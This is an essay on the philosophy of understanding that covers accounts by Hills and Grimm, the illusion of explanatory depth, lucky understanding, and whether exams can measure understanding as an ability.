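# Understanding as a set of abilities, and whether a test can measure it

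## Understanding, knowing, and feeling that one understands

Understanding, in the sense that interests philosophers of knowledge and of science, is what people have when they see how something works or why it happened. For example, a mechanic understands an engine, and an investigator understands why a house burned down. For most of the twentieth century, epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, dealt with how people come to know single facts, while philosophers of science were wary of understanding because it seemed too psychological. Interest revived towards the end of the century. Many philosophers now hold that to understand a thing is to be able to do something with it, such as explain it, draw conclusions from it, or say what would happen if circumstances were different.

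Two students, Anna and Ben, have read the same textbook page on the tides. Both can write in an exam that the sea rises and falls because of the moon's gravitational pull, but Anna has only memorised the sentence, while Ben can use it. If a teacher asks what would happen if the moon were farther away, he works out that the tides would be weaker, and he can say why it matters that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side.

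Anna's belief is true and comes from a reliable book, so on most accounts of knowledge she knows it. But she doesn't grasp how the cause and the effect are connected, and this shows only when someone asks her a question the book didn't answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* notes that it is easy to imagine a student who has memorised many facts and understands very little, but much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot and knows hardly anything.

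### Kinds of understanding

Stephen Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, sorts the uses of the verb "understand" by their grammar. Mary may understand *that* her class starts in an hour, which is little more than a cautious way of saying that she knows it. She may understand *why* the coffee spilled, which philosophers call understanding why. Or she may understand the New York subway system, which they call objectual understanding because its object is a whole subject matter or system. There is also linguistic understanding, which is competence with words and their meanings. Anna has it, since she knows what every word in her sentence about the tides means. Linguistic understanding belongs to the philosophy of language and is not discussed further here.

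Understanding why and objectual understanding are more alike than the grammar suggests. We sometimes say that Paul knows a lot about Congress but doesn't really know Congress, and Grimm takes this to mean that Paul cannot say how the parts of the institution affect one another. Understanding why the coffee spilled has the same structure on a smaller scale. A woman's knee knocked the table and the cup went over, and someone who understands the spill sees that whether the cup spilled depended on the knock.

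### Grasping, and the demand for truth

Grimm objects to the view, proposed in roughly this form by Jonathan Kvanvig and others, that understanding why the coffee spilled is simply knowing the cause. He argues that a person can learn a cause too easily for that knowledge to count as understanding. If a reliable witness tells me that the knock spilled the coffee, I know the cause. I might still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether the cup would have gone over with no knock at all. Hardly anyone is actually unable to answer these questions, and Grimm claims only that such a person is possible. But that possibility is enough to show that answering them takes some mental work beyond accepting what the witness said.

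Whatever that work achieves is usually called "grasping". The word is a placeholder for what separates understanding by means of a true explanation from only believing it, and theories of understanding differ largely in what they take that to be. Grasping does not always take effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes someone who asks a friend why she is late and gets the answer "traffic". He understands at once, seemingly on her word alone. Presumably he already knew how traffic delays people, so her answer supplied the one fact he was missing. Anna has no comparable background knowledge about gravity and the sea.

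Philosophers call a state factive if a person can be in it only when its content is true. Knowledge is the standard example, since nobody can know that a shop is open when it is shut. Most writers think that understanding why is also factive, and that whatever grasping is, what is grasped must be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a man believes that an arsonist burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. He does not understand why his house burned down, however well the arson story fits his other beliefs.

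Grimm gives a more awkward case, in which a shaman in the café watches the coffee spill and believes that he caused it by willing it. He has some excuse, because people have always humoured him about his powers. He can also answer further questions without hesitation, saying, for example, that the cup would have stayed upright had he not willed the spill. Grimm, adapting a distinction of Wesley Salmon's, credits the shaman with subjective understanding and reserves objective understanding for people whose picture of the world is more or less correct. The shaman's answers are fluent but wrong, since the cup would have tipped over whatever he willed. So if understanding is an ability, it must be an ability to get the answers right.

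The demand for truth has to be looser for objectual understanding, because no expert would understand her own field if a single false belief disqualified her. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that even central beliefs can be false. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has some understanding of evolution, and Copernicus understood the planets better than his predecessors did, although he gave the earth a circular orbit. Pritchard replies that scientists can work with a falsehood without believing it, as physicists do when they treat gas molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. This reply works for gases but hardly for Copernicus or the child, who believed what they said. Still, truth must matter to some degree, because otherwise a coherent hallucination would count as understanding. Most likely, understanding a subject comes in degrees, and errors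 reduce it but do not always destroy it.

### Abilities and what-if questions

A disposition is a property that we define by what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile even in the cupboard, because it would break if someone struck it. An ability is a disposition to succeed at a kind of task when one tries in suitable circumstances. A good swimmer still has the ability to swim while she is asleep, and she does not lose it because she once got cramp. A beginner who hits the bullseye with his first dart does not necessarily have the ability to hit it. One performance, good or bad, is only evidence about an ability, and it can mislead, since things sometimes behave as if they had a disposition they lack.

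If understanding is an ability, it is commonly taken to be the ability to answer what James Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, or what-if questions for short. His *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to these questions. On his account, a good explanation lets one work out how the outcome would have changed if some condition had been different, so it must do more than cite what happened before the event.

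A block sliding down a ramp, the sort of textbook problem that Woodward draws on, shows what this comes to. The block's acceleration is

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared), θ is the angle of the ramp and μ measures the friction between block and ramp. With a 30-degree ramp and μ at 0.2, the answer is about 3.2 metres per second squared. A student can memorise that figure, and even the formula, and have nothing more. A student who understands can say what follows if someone tilts the ramp to 45 degrees (the acceleration rises to about 5.5), or waxes it (friction falls, so the block gains speed faster), or doubles the weight of the block. Doubling the weight changes nothing, because mass does not appear in the formula, and people who merely half understand tend to get this one wrong. At 10 degrees the formula gives a negative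 number: a block already moving will slow down and stop.

### Why the feeling is a poor guide

People usually judge whether they understand something by a feeling that things have fallen into place, rather than by asking themselves what-if questions. Carl Hempel, the leading mid-twentieth-century theorist of scientific explanation, distrusted understanding for this reason. In 1966 he pointed out that a bad explanation can relieve someone's puzzlement and give him the sense of having understood. Such answers were "not adequate for the purposes of science", which requires testable claims. Conspiracy theories, for example, satisfy their audience more thoroughly than most explanations do.

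Hempel's worry is sound, but it applies only to the feeling of understanding, not to understanding itself. Michael Friedman observed in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, because one must believe what one knows, and nobody concludes from this that knowledge is a matter of taste. Henk de Regt later explicitly separated the feeling from understanding, on the grounds that one can have the feeling and be wrong, so it is not sufficient, and one can understand something without feeling anything in particular, so it is not necessary.

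In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, then at Yale University, published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in far more detail than they do. Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale. Julianne Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes the training, which used explanations of a crossbow to show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like. According to the summary in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Next they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation. Along the way, they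 rated their original understanding again.

The ratings dropped. Many participants were surprised, and some shocked, at how little they could produce. Warning participants about the test reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015). The effect was largely specific to explanation. People who rated their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta changed their ratings much less, so the result is hard to attribute to general overconfidence.

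A falling rating could also reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to drift towards the average when measured again. Wilson notes that nobody had tested this directly. Regression does not seem to explain the whole fall, however, because it should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, leaving the average roughly unchanged. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest instead that people first rate how well they grasp what a device is for, and rate their grasp of the mechanism only after trying to explain it. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary English. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker does not want to hear about radio waves.

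In three experiments, Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood something unrelated, such as how snow forms. So the drop can't come only from people discovering a gap in their knowledge of zippers. Part of it seems to be a general loss of confidence. This makes the rating people give after trying to explain something a weaker measure of what they understand, but it doesn't make the rating they gave beforehand any more accurate.

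The causes Keil suggests come mostly from everyday life. When a bicycle is in front of us, we can see how the parts connect, and we mistake what we can see for what we already know. Knowing what brakes do makes us feel, wrongly, that we also understand the brake lines and pads. We have little idea what a complete explanation would look like, and we give one so rarely that we have no record of our failures. Later researchers have added other people's knowledge as a cause. When Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants that scientists understood certain natural phenomena, which the researchers had invented, and that the explanation was easy to get, participants rated their own understanding higher. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that search engines and AI systems will make the illusion worse as answers become easier to find.

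### From feeling to performance

If the feeling of understanding is unreliable, we need another way to tell who understands. Like many philosophers, Petri Ylikoski (2009) concludes in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that we should look at what people can do. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that understanding is an ability and not an experience, and he describes three ways of showing it. A person who understands a machine can control it, repair it when it fails and perhaps build another. Where she cannot intervene, as with the weather, she can predict what will happen. She can also explain, which scientists need to do because their colleagues cannot use a skill that is never put into words. Each of these abilities also gives a rough measure of depth. The more faults she can repair, or the more varied the why-questions she can answer, the better she understands.

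Ylikoski adds that we judge whether someone's mental model is correct by her performance, not by guessing at what is in her head, and he concludes that understanding is "a behavioral concept". The psychological experiments don't establish that conclusion. They show that the feeling of understanding is bad evidence of understanding, and they suggest that performance is much better evidence, but one could accept both points and still think that understanding is whatever produces the performance.

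Either way, it matters which performances count. Alison Hills holds that understanding why takes a kind of intellectual control over an explanation. Grimm emphasizes the ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system affects the others, and de Regt emphasizes scientists' skill in using a theory. On all three accounts, Ben understands and Anna doesn't, and all three kinds of ability seem testable, since an examiner can set the tasks and mark the results. But an exam has perhaps twenty questions, and Anna, who learned one answer by heart, can learn twenty. If understanding shows in what people can do, can a test measure it, and can it still do so when people are aiming for the score?

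## Hills: understanding why as control over an explanation

If Anna can learn twenty answers by heart, anyone who defines understanding as an ability has to say what Ben can do that she still can't. Alison Hills, a moral philosopher at Oxford, lists such abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016). She starts from the literal meaning of "grasp". Someone holding a ball controls it and can turn it over, throw it or pass it to someone else. Hills thinks that a person who understands why something is so has similar control over the explanation, which she calls cognitive control. The person controls the relation between a fact and the reason for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means being able to "manipulate" the two, for example by drawing various inferences from how they are related.

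### The six abilities

Call the fact p and the reason for it q. To understand why p, someone must believe that p and believe that q is why p, and both beliefs must be true. So far this fits Anna as well as Ben. Hills adds that, in suitable circumstances, the person can successfully

1. follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. infer p, or that p is probable, from q;
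4. infer p′, or that p′ is probable, from q′, where p′ and q′ resemble p and q without being identical to them;
5. give q as the right explanation when she has the information that p;
6. give q′ as the right explanation when she has the information that p′.

In her example, giving money to charity is right (p) because we owe assistance to the very needy (q). If Ben understands why, he can follow a friend's argument that some people have no food or medicine and that those with plenty owe them help, and he would notice if she left out a step. He can make the same case to his younger sister in his own words. From the bare statement that we owe assistance to the very needy, he can conclude that giving to charity is right. He can also reason about a similar case. If a flood drives the family next door out of their house and they need beds more than money, he can conclude that he ought to offer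 them his spare room, even if nobody has ever discussed such a case with him.

He can also work backwards. If someone asks him why giving is right, he points to the recipients' need, not to the donor's tax relief or the warm feeling of giving. If he hears that a rich country ought to open its grain stores during a famine abroad, he can explain why. Hills lists the backward steps separately from the forward ones, which seems right, because people can be good at one and poor at the other. A medical student may know which symptoms a disease causes and still fail to name the disease in a patient who has them.

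The list may be incomplete, at least for morality. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a drug that many people desperately need and then raise its price. He can explain that this would be wrong because he couldn't justify it to the people who would go without. But he doesn't treat the wrongness as a reason not to do it. Dishaw concludes that the manager lacks some moral understanding even though he fully understands why the act is wrong. Similarly, a man could have all six abilities with respect to charity and never see that any of it bears on what he should do with his own money. This matters less for subjects like the tides, where an explanation need not bear on how anyone should act.

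### Why knowing why is not enough

Suppose a reliable friend tells Anna that giving to charity is right because we owe assistance to the very needy, and Anna believes her. On the usual view of testimony, Anna now knows that giving is right and knows why. But she may have only a dim sense of how the two claims are connected, and when the flood comes she may have no idea whether the friend's remark bears on the neighbours. Hills takes this to show that knowing why is not sufficient for understanding why. Anna can get the knowledge from testimony but not the ability to judge new cases, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle by being told how. In her work on ethics, Hills uses the same idea to explain why it seems odd to decide that eating meat is wrong simply on somebody else's word, when we happily take a stranger's word for the time of a train. In moral matters we want understanding, which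 on her view another person can't easily give us.

The friend could add that the neighbours need help too, and that this is why Anna should offer them a room. But even if Anna learned a hundred such reasons, she might not be able to work out the next case. Hills argues that no number of extra propositions guarantees this ability. Understanding why is open-ended, in that it extends beyond any list of cases a person already knows.

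Knowing a general principle would not replace the whole list. If Anna knew that people who can help the very needy with little sacrifice ought to do so, she would still have to see that a family without beds counts as very needy and that giving up a spare room counts as a small sacrifice before she could deduce the verdict on the neighbours. A person can know a rule without being able to see what falls under it. Adding rules about need and sacrifice would not solve this, because she would have to see what falls under those rules too.

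Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls them "especially unspecial". They are the ordinary reasoning skills that scientists use whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan makes a related point about knowledge. To know that a traffic light is red, I must be able to track its colour, so that I would have been right if it had been green. If knowledge also requires abilities, having them doesn't distinguish understanding from knowledge. Kunihisa Morita thinks Sullivan is confused, because people acquire the abilities on Hills's list by coming to understand, whereas they must use the abilities Sullivan describes to know anything at all.

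Morita seems right that being able to track the colour of a light falls far short of being able to explain a new case. Khalifa's suggestion that Ben gets from charity to the flooded neighbours by ordinary reasoning alone is harder to dismiss, and may well be right. But in that case, Ben differs from Anna in being disposed to reason that way with this material, and hearing Anna repeat what she knows gives us no evidence that she has this disposition.

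Other critics think Hills makes testimony look weaker than it is. They can point to the friend who explained her lateness with the word "traffic", but Hills can accommodate that case because the listener was missing only one fact. The encyclopedia also mentions Xingming Hu's argument that knowing a cause already brings a low degree of understanding, which testimony can therefore pass on. If Hu is right, Anna understands a little, and the disagreement is partly about where on a scale the word "understands" starts to apply.

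### Understanding by luck

Hills also argues that someone can understand why something is so without knowing why it is so. She uses three cases in which someone learns about Napoleon. To make these concrete, suppose a pupil reads that Napoleon's army came to ruin in Russia because it outran its supplies. Suppose also that this explanation is correct, and that she can put it in her own words and apply it to other armies.

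With environmental luck, the book is accurate and its author knew the subject, but every other book within reach is full of mistakes, and the pupil happened to pick the good one. With Gettier luck, the book is right only by accident, for example because its author made the story up. (Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified, true belief can fall short of knowledge because its truth is a coincidence.) With defeated evidence, nothing is wrong with the book, but the pupil has misleading evidence that it is unreliable and believes it anyway. Most philosophers would deny that she knows why the army was ruined in any of these cases. Hills holds that she understands why in all of them, because she has cognitive control over a correct explanation, however she came by it.

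Duncan Pritchard agrees with Hills only in part. In *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*'s version of his example, Nero comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused the fire. She correctly blames a faulty breaker box. Nero doesn't realise that many of the people around him are only dressed up as firefighters, and that he might easily have asked one of them instead. Pritchard thinks that Nero understands why his house is burning although he doesn't know why. But he denies that someone can gain understanding by Gettier luck. He thinks understanding is an achievement that a person reaches through her own ability, and that she must come to grasp the explanation in the right kind of way, which excludes getting it from a lie that happens to be true.

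Grimm (*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, 2006) resists both of them. He was writing ten years before Hills, against Jonathan Kvanvig, who had defended a view close to hers. In one of Grimm's examples, the CIA slips a drug into Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and a vase crashing to the floor, and by coincidence this is really happening in front of him. His belief about why the vase fell is true, but the drug could just as easily have shown him a cat or a Frisbee. Grimm says Albert doesn't understand why the vase fell. He says the same about someone who reads a correct explanation in a history book whose author based it on a single sample. It is hard to see how the reader could understand the events if the author doesn't.

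Grimm replies differently to environmental luck, arguing that knowledge often survives it. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one of the books has it right. Asked which child knows the capital, most people name the one whose book said Vienna, even though he was lucky. People stop crediting him with knowledge when the luck is more glaring, for example if he has just believed twenty other books that were all false. But Grimm argues that they then stop crediting him with understanding too, so knowledge and understanding "sway together".

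How much this challenges Hills's account depends on the example. Grimm also describes Becky, who sees a blacksmith's hammer come down on a chestnut and concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right this time, but the blacksmith usually heats the anvil and times his swing so that the hammer just touches the chestnut as it bursts from the heat. Grimm denies that Becky understands, because she would have named the wrong cause in 99 cases out of 100. Hills can agree, since someone who wrongly explains the other 99 chestnuts may well lack the ability to explain similar cases. Albert is more of a problem for her. He knows how dogs, tables and vases behave, and he would answer questions about similar accidents as well as anyone. If he doesn't understand why the vase fell, the reason must be how he came by his belief.

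Finnur Dellsén also defends the view that understanding can survive defeated evidence. He imagines someone who correctly grasps how a car engine works and then gets misleading evidence that her informant was unreliable. Dellsén thinks she still understands the engine. Cristóbal de Losada disagrees. In *Understanding Requires Knowledge*, he argues that Hills's account forces her to credit people with understanding in some very unattractive cases. He also thinks the requirements for acting for a reason give us general grounds to expect understanding to require knowledge. Experiments on whether ordinary people allow lucky understanding have produced mixed results, so neither side can appeal to a firm common intuition.

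If Hills is right, an examiner doesn't need to know where a student's explanation came from, because anyone who can do the six things understands. If Grimm is right, Albert and a sober witness could give identical answers to every question about the vase, but only the witness would understand why it fell. No test of what they can do with the explanation would tell them apart. This is probably a small worry in practice, since few students learn their explanations from hallucinations, and a student who relies on a bad source will usually have picked up errors that a test will reveal.

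### Degrees of understanding

Few people have perfected all six abilities, and Hills doesn't require that. Understanding why comes in degrees, because a person can have more or fewer of the abilities, and each to a greater or lesser extent. A child might follow an explanation of why giving to charity is right without being able to repeat it. An older child can explain it but gets confused when the needy person is also a thief. An adult who has thought about the matter can handle that case and many others.

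In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) builds a formal logic for claims of this kind. Wei uses the example of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding in a classroom but not in an undergraduate seminar, and an undergraduate who passes in the seminar may not pass before a panel of astrophysicists. The standard rises from one setting to the next, but each person's understanding stays the same.

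In the logic, the formula Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the n-th standard for understanding why φ, with higher values of n for more demanding standards. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, and some higher level m is a working scientist's understanding. Anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones. The formula (i ≻ j)φ means that i understands why φ better than j does. Ideal understanding, Uᵢ^ω φ, requires meeting every finite standard.

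Explanations have grades too, and only one with a high enough grade can support a high level of understanding. An explanation that combines alternatives is less specific than each alternative alone. For example, saying that a forest fire was started by lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line fault doesn't identify which of the four caused it. Wei therefore always gives a combination of alternatives a lower grade than any of the explanations in it, unless one of them already has the lowest grade, zero, which supports no understanding.

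Wei's logic shows that talk of better and worse understanding can be made consistent and precise, but the user has to rank the standards. Wei explicitly leaves open what makes one standard stronger than another, which might be how specific an explanation is, how well it fits with the rest of science, or how well it holds up when circumstances change. The logic also puts levels of understanding in a single order, which may not be possible for Hills's abilities. Ben may be better than his teacher at judging new cases but worse at putting his reasons into words. Which of them understands better then depends on how much weight each ability gets, which Hills does not specify.

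Partial understanding raises another difficulty for Hills, who holds that a person can understand why something is true only if she believes that it is true. Dishaw imagines a journalist who is about to leave for a war zone and has to decide how much to tell her family. She carefully weighs the fact that she would be lying against the sleepless nights the truth would give them, and decides to lie. Suppose that telling the truth was the right thing to do. On Hills's account, she can't even partially understand why it was right, because she doesn't believe that it was. Yet she clearly understands a good deal about her situation. A defender of Hills can say that she understands some smaller fact, such as why lying to her family would be wrong to some extent. Dishaw thinks this reply won't always work, because a person may also get the smaller facts wrong, or never form a view about them, and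 still be sensitive to the right considerations. Examiners give marks for the working as well as for the answer for the same reason.

### Are similar cases too much to ask?

Hills's argument depends mostly on the two abilities that concern p′ and q′, since these are what testimony fails to pass on. They are also the easiest to object to, because it may seem that someone can understand why one thing is so without being able to judge similar things. For example, surely I can understand why this cup spilled without having any views on other cups.

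Hills replies that, in practice, we find out whether someone understands by asking "What if...?" questions, such as what would have happened if the table had been heavier or the cup half empty. If the person has no idea, we begin to doubt that she understood the spill.

This reply shows that ordinary practice treats some ability to handle similar cases as part of understanding, or at least as the best available sign of it. It doesn't show how wide the range of cases has to be, and the objection sounds reasonable or unreasonable depending on which cases one imagines. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled should also be able to explain a tea spill, but it would be harsh to say that she doesn't understand the coffee spill because she can't predict what coffee would do in a spacecraft. Since understanding comes in degrees, Hills can say that someone who can handle the tea case but not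 the spacecraft case understands the spill well enough for everyday purposes. That still leaves open how much a person must be able to do in order to understand it at all.

### The list as a test specification

An exam board could use Hills's list to decide what to test. Four of the abilities concern a single explanation that the student can know in advance: following it, putting it in her own words, inferring the fact from the reason, and naming the reason for the fact. Anna can prepare for all of these. She can learn that need goes with giving to charity, and recite the pair in either order. She can also memorise a paraphrase that her tutor wrote, because the examiner can see only that her words differ from the textbook's. To check that she has followed an explanation, the examiner has to ask her a question. If it is about the explanation itself, she can rehearse the answer, and if it is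 about a new case, it tests a different ability.

The two remaining abilities, inferring new conclusions and explaining new facts, both concern similar cases. Anna lacks them, so a test meant to separate her from Ben has to rely on them. But Hills doesn't say how similar the cases should be. Replacing one famine charity with another hardly changes anything. Asking about the flooded neighbours is fair. But philosophers disagree about whether we owe assistance to people who will live a thousand years from now, so a wrong answer to that question would be poor evidence that someone doesn't understand why giving to charity is right. The same problem arises with Becky, because whether she can explain similar cases depends on whether a chestnut that bursts from heat is similar to one that a hammer has smashed.

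Hills also does not say how many cases to use, what the pass mark should be, or what mixture of cases to include. The mixture matters a great deal, because if every case in the exam involves people in desperate need, a student who has learned to write "it is right, because they are needy" will get full marks without thinking. The examiner has to include cases where the reason is missing, such as an appeal for a wealthy school's rowing club, or where people are needy but money would do no good. The ability to infer the right conclusion presumably covers these cases too, but Hills's list describes it as drawing a conclusion that resembles p, which does not draw attention to them.

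None of this need be a fault in an account of what understanding is. We can say that someone is able to swim without specifying how far or in how rough water. But a swimming examiner has to choose a distance and a pool, and anyone testing understanding why has to make similar choices. If the test were ten questions about overseas charities, Anna could pass by learning a single sentence. She couldn't answer a question about the flooded neighbours unless someone had told her about that case too.

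## Grimm: grasping as seeing what depends on what

Hills leaves the examiner to decide which new cases are similar enough to ask about. Stephen Grimm's account gives more guidance. On his view, someone who grasps how the parts of a thing depend on one another can work out what a change in one part would do to the rest, so an examiner can go through the parts and ask about each. Grimm has held a view of this kind since 2006, but he has revised his account of what sort of knowledge grasping is and has gone back and forth on whether a person can acquire it through luck.

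### From assent to a mobile mind

In 2006 Grimm mainly wanted to show that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so he argued that luck rules out both. But knowledge requires belief, and believing an explanation is not enough for understanding it. A student can accept every step of a proof on trust and still not see how the theorem depends on those steps.

Grimm suggested that the student lacks the ability to answer Woodward's what-if questions. He borrowed a picture from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which someone who grasps a connection can tell that wiggling one variable will make another wiggle. To keep understanding as a kind of knowledge, he proposed that some beliefs are "thicker" than others because they combine accepting a claim with grasping it. He modeled this on a priori knowledge, which doesn't rest on experience, such as knowing that 2 + 2 = 4 by seeing for oneself that it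 must be so.

In *Understanding*, drafted in 2009, Grimm said more about grasping. Hills compares it to holding a ball, but Grimm compares it to working a lever, which a person can switch from one position to another while watching what the rest of the mechanism does. So whatever a person grasps must have parts that could be in different states. Understanding now seemed to him to be a form of know-how, which made him more willing to accept that someone could come to understand something by luck. If Paul can fix my computer, I will say that he knows how to fix it, even if I learn that he acquired the skill by luck.

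Five years later, Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, replied to Hills and Duncan Pritchard, who both hold that a person can know a cause without understanding its effect. In Pritchard's example, a boy comes home to find his house has burned down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. Grimm thinks "knowing the cause" could describe two different states. The boy might only accept the chief's statement and repeat it to his friends. Or he might see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, in which case he has some understanding of the fire.

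Grimm compares this with arithmetic. Someone who reads on a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth. If a teacher tells her that the sum is necessarily 293, she knows that too, but she still hasn't seen that it couldn't have come out differently. Grimm had already made the comparison with a priori knowledge in 2006, when he still described grasping as a richer way of accepting a claim. In 2014 he argued that the person grasps the relation between the numbers, or between the wiring and the fire, rather than a claim. He also accepted, with some hesitation, that knowledge of this kind can be lucky.

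Grimm (2015) gives the latest version in *Understanding and Transparency*, a chapter printed in 2017. He uses the psychologist Alison Gopnik's "causal maps", in which points stand for variables and arrows show which variables depend on which. On a map of the coffee spill, an arrow runs from the woman's knee to the cup, and no arrow runs from the music or the time of day. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because every point can take different values, and he argues that a mind that takes one in must be mobile too. A person who accepts on an expert's word that the map is accurate, but can do nothing further with it, doesn't understand what it shows.

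This is close to the lever of 2009, but a map has definite parts that one can count. On luck, Grimm returned to something like his first position. If a man reads the true cause of some event in animal entrails, he doesn't understand the event, however good his reasons for trusting entrails, because his map has to be reliably connected to the world. Albert hallucinated the very accident that was happening in front of him. Grimm denied him understanding in 2006, had grounds for allowing it in 2014, and by 2017 had grounds for denying it again. Grimm's account of the ability to answer what-if questions hardly changed over that time.

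### Six variables and 729 questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces one of Gopnik's maps, which has six variables. Z and Y affect S, S affects R, S and Y together affect X, and X affects W. The variables could, for example, describe a hot tub in which everything is either on or off, where Z is the timer and Y is the power supply.

| Variable | Depends on | On when | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
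| Pump (S) | timer, power | both are on | 4 |
| Jets (R) | pump | the pump is on | 2 |
| Heater (X) | pump, power | both are on | 4 |
| Warm water (W) | heater | the heater is on | 2 |

Each entry gives the state of a variable for one combination of its causes. The pump has two causes, each of which can be on or off, so it needs four entries, and the whole tub needs twelve. Ben also has to know whether the timer and the power start on or off. Suppose both are on, so everything is running.

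Ben has to see what a change would leave alone as well as what it would affect. If the timer broke and stayed off, the pump would stop, which would stop the jets and the heater, and the water would go cold. If someone disconnected the heater, the water would go cold but nothing else would change, because no arrow leads from the heater back to the pump.

The third question is harder. Suppose the power fails and someone keeps the pump going with a hand crank. The jets would run, but the heater would stay off, because it needs power as well as a working pump. Nobody could learn this by watching the tub in normal use, because the heater is then on exactly when the pump is. A careful observer might well conclude that the heater needs only the pump, and so get the third question wrong after answering the first two correctly.

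There are 3⁶ = 729 questions of this type, because each of the six variables can be left alone, forced on or forced off. In 64 of them all six variables are fixed, so there is nothing left to work out. For the others, Ben sets the fixed variables as instructed, ignoring whatever normally controls them, and follows the arrows. He starts with the timer and the power, goes on to the pump, then to the jets and the heater, and finishes with the water, looking up one entry at each step. With twelve entries and two starting values, he can answer all 729 questions.

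If Anna relies on memory alone, she needs 729 rows. She could shorten her list by noticing that the timer makes no difference while somebody is cranking the pump, but she would then have begun to use the map. The gap grows quickly with the size of the system. With twenty on/off variables, each with at most two causes, Ben needs at most 80 entries and Anna needs about 3.5 billion rows. Grimm doesn't do this arithmetic, but it supports his claim that having a map in mind differs from having a stock of answers.

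It also shows how hard a misunderstanding can be to detect. The observer who thinks the heater needs only the pump is wrong only when the power is off, the pump is running anyway and nobody has fixed the heater. That happens in 27 of the 729 combinations, so she would get the other 702 right.

### Can anyone see a cause?

Pritchard objects to the comparison with arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that we know simple sums by rational insight, which means seeing by thought alone that something must be so, and that we don't learn causes this way. He is surely right, since nobody who had never come across an onion could work out just by thinking that chopping one makes the eyes water. The comparison therefore fails if it was meant to explain how people discover causes.

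Grimm had said in advance that his account doesn't depend on it, but the hot tub example suggests he can keep part of it. Ben has to get his twelve entries from experience, by tinkering with the tub or by asking someone who has. Once he has them, he can work out the 729 answers by reasoning alone. So using a map may be rather like seeing that a sum must come out as it does, though learning the map is nothing like that.

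This defence makes it less clear why Grimm needs a special, non-propositional kind of knowledge. Ben could write his entries down as twelve sentences. If Anna memorised them and still couldn't answer the question about the power cut, we might just say that she can't put them together. Grimm has a partial reply in Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise, who accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion, even after accepting more sentences. The story shows that understanding takes more than accepting sentences. It is harder to say whether it also takes knowledge of a different kind of object or just skill in reasoning with ordinary knowledge, and Ben could answer the same questions either way.

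### The onion and the chemist

A more practical disagreement is about how much of the mechanism a person has to know. When Grimm chops onions and his eyes water, he thinks he understands why, though he can't say what about onions causes it. A chemist would mention the sulphur compounds that chopping releases. She could add that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion without them would have none. Grimm thinks she understands more than he does, but that he still understands something. If understanding required the chemistry, it would be hard to see why it didn't also require basic physics, and then hardly anyone would understand anything.

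Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, thinks this is too generous. If a man says he understands why his eyes are watering but, when pressed, can only point at the onion, his listeners will feel misled. Pritchard's own example is Kate, a competent chemist who hears from a better-informed colleague that oxygen caused a certain reaction but can't say why it did. According to Pritchard, she knows the cause but doesn't understand the reaction at all, because she has no idea how oxygen produced it. He does allow that a very rough idea of how onions make people cry would give someone a limited understanding.

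Pritchard's line between no understanding and a little is difficult to draw because there is no limit to how rough a rough idea can be, so Grimm's talk of degrees seems the better way to describe most people. But Kate's case also shows that some what-if questions are too easy. Anyone who has heard that oxygen caused the reaction can say that without oxygen there would have been no reaction, because that is more or less what "caused" means. Grimm partly admits this, since he suspects that nobody can really believe a claim of the form "this happened because of that" without seeing at least this much.

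Kate can give an answer of this sort just by knowing English, so it is almost no evidence that she knows any chemistry. The answer can also be wrong. Anna could infer from her textbook sentence that there would be no tides without the moon, but the sun raises smaller tides too. So an examiner who follows Grimm should give little credit for predicting that the effect will disappear if the cause is removed. He should ask about the steps in between, or about cases where something else could produce the same effect.

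### Where nothing is caused

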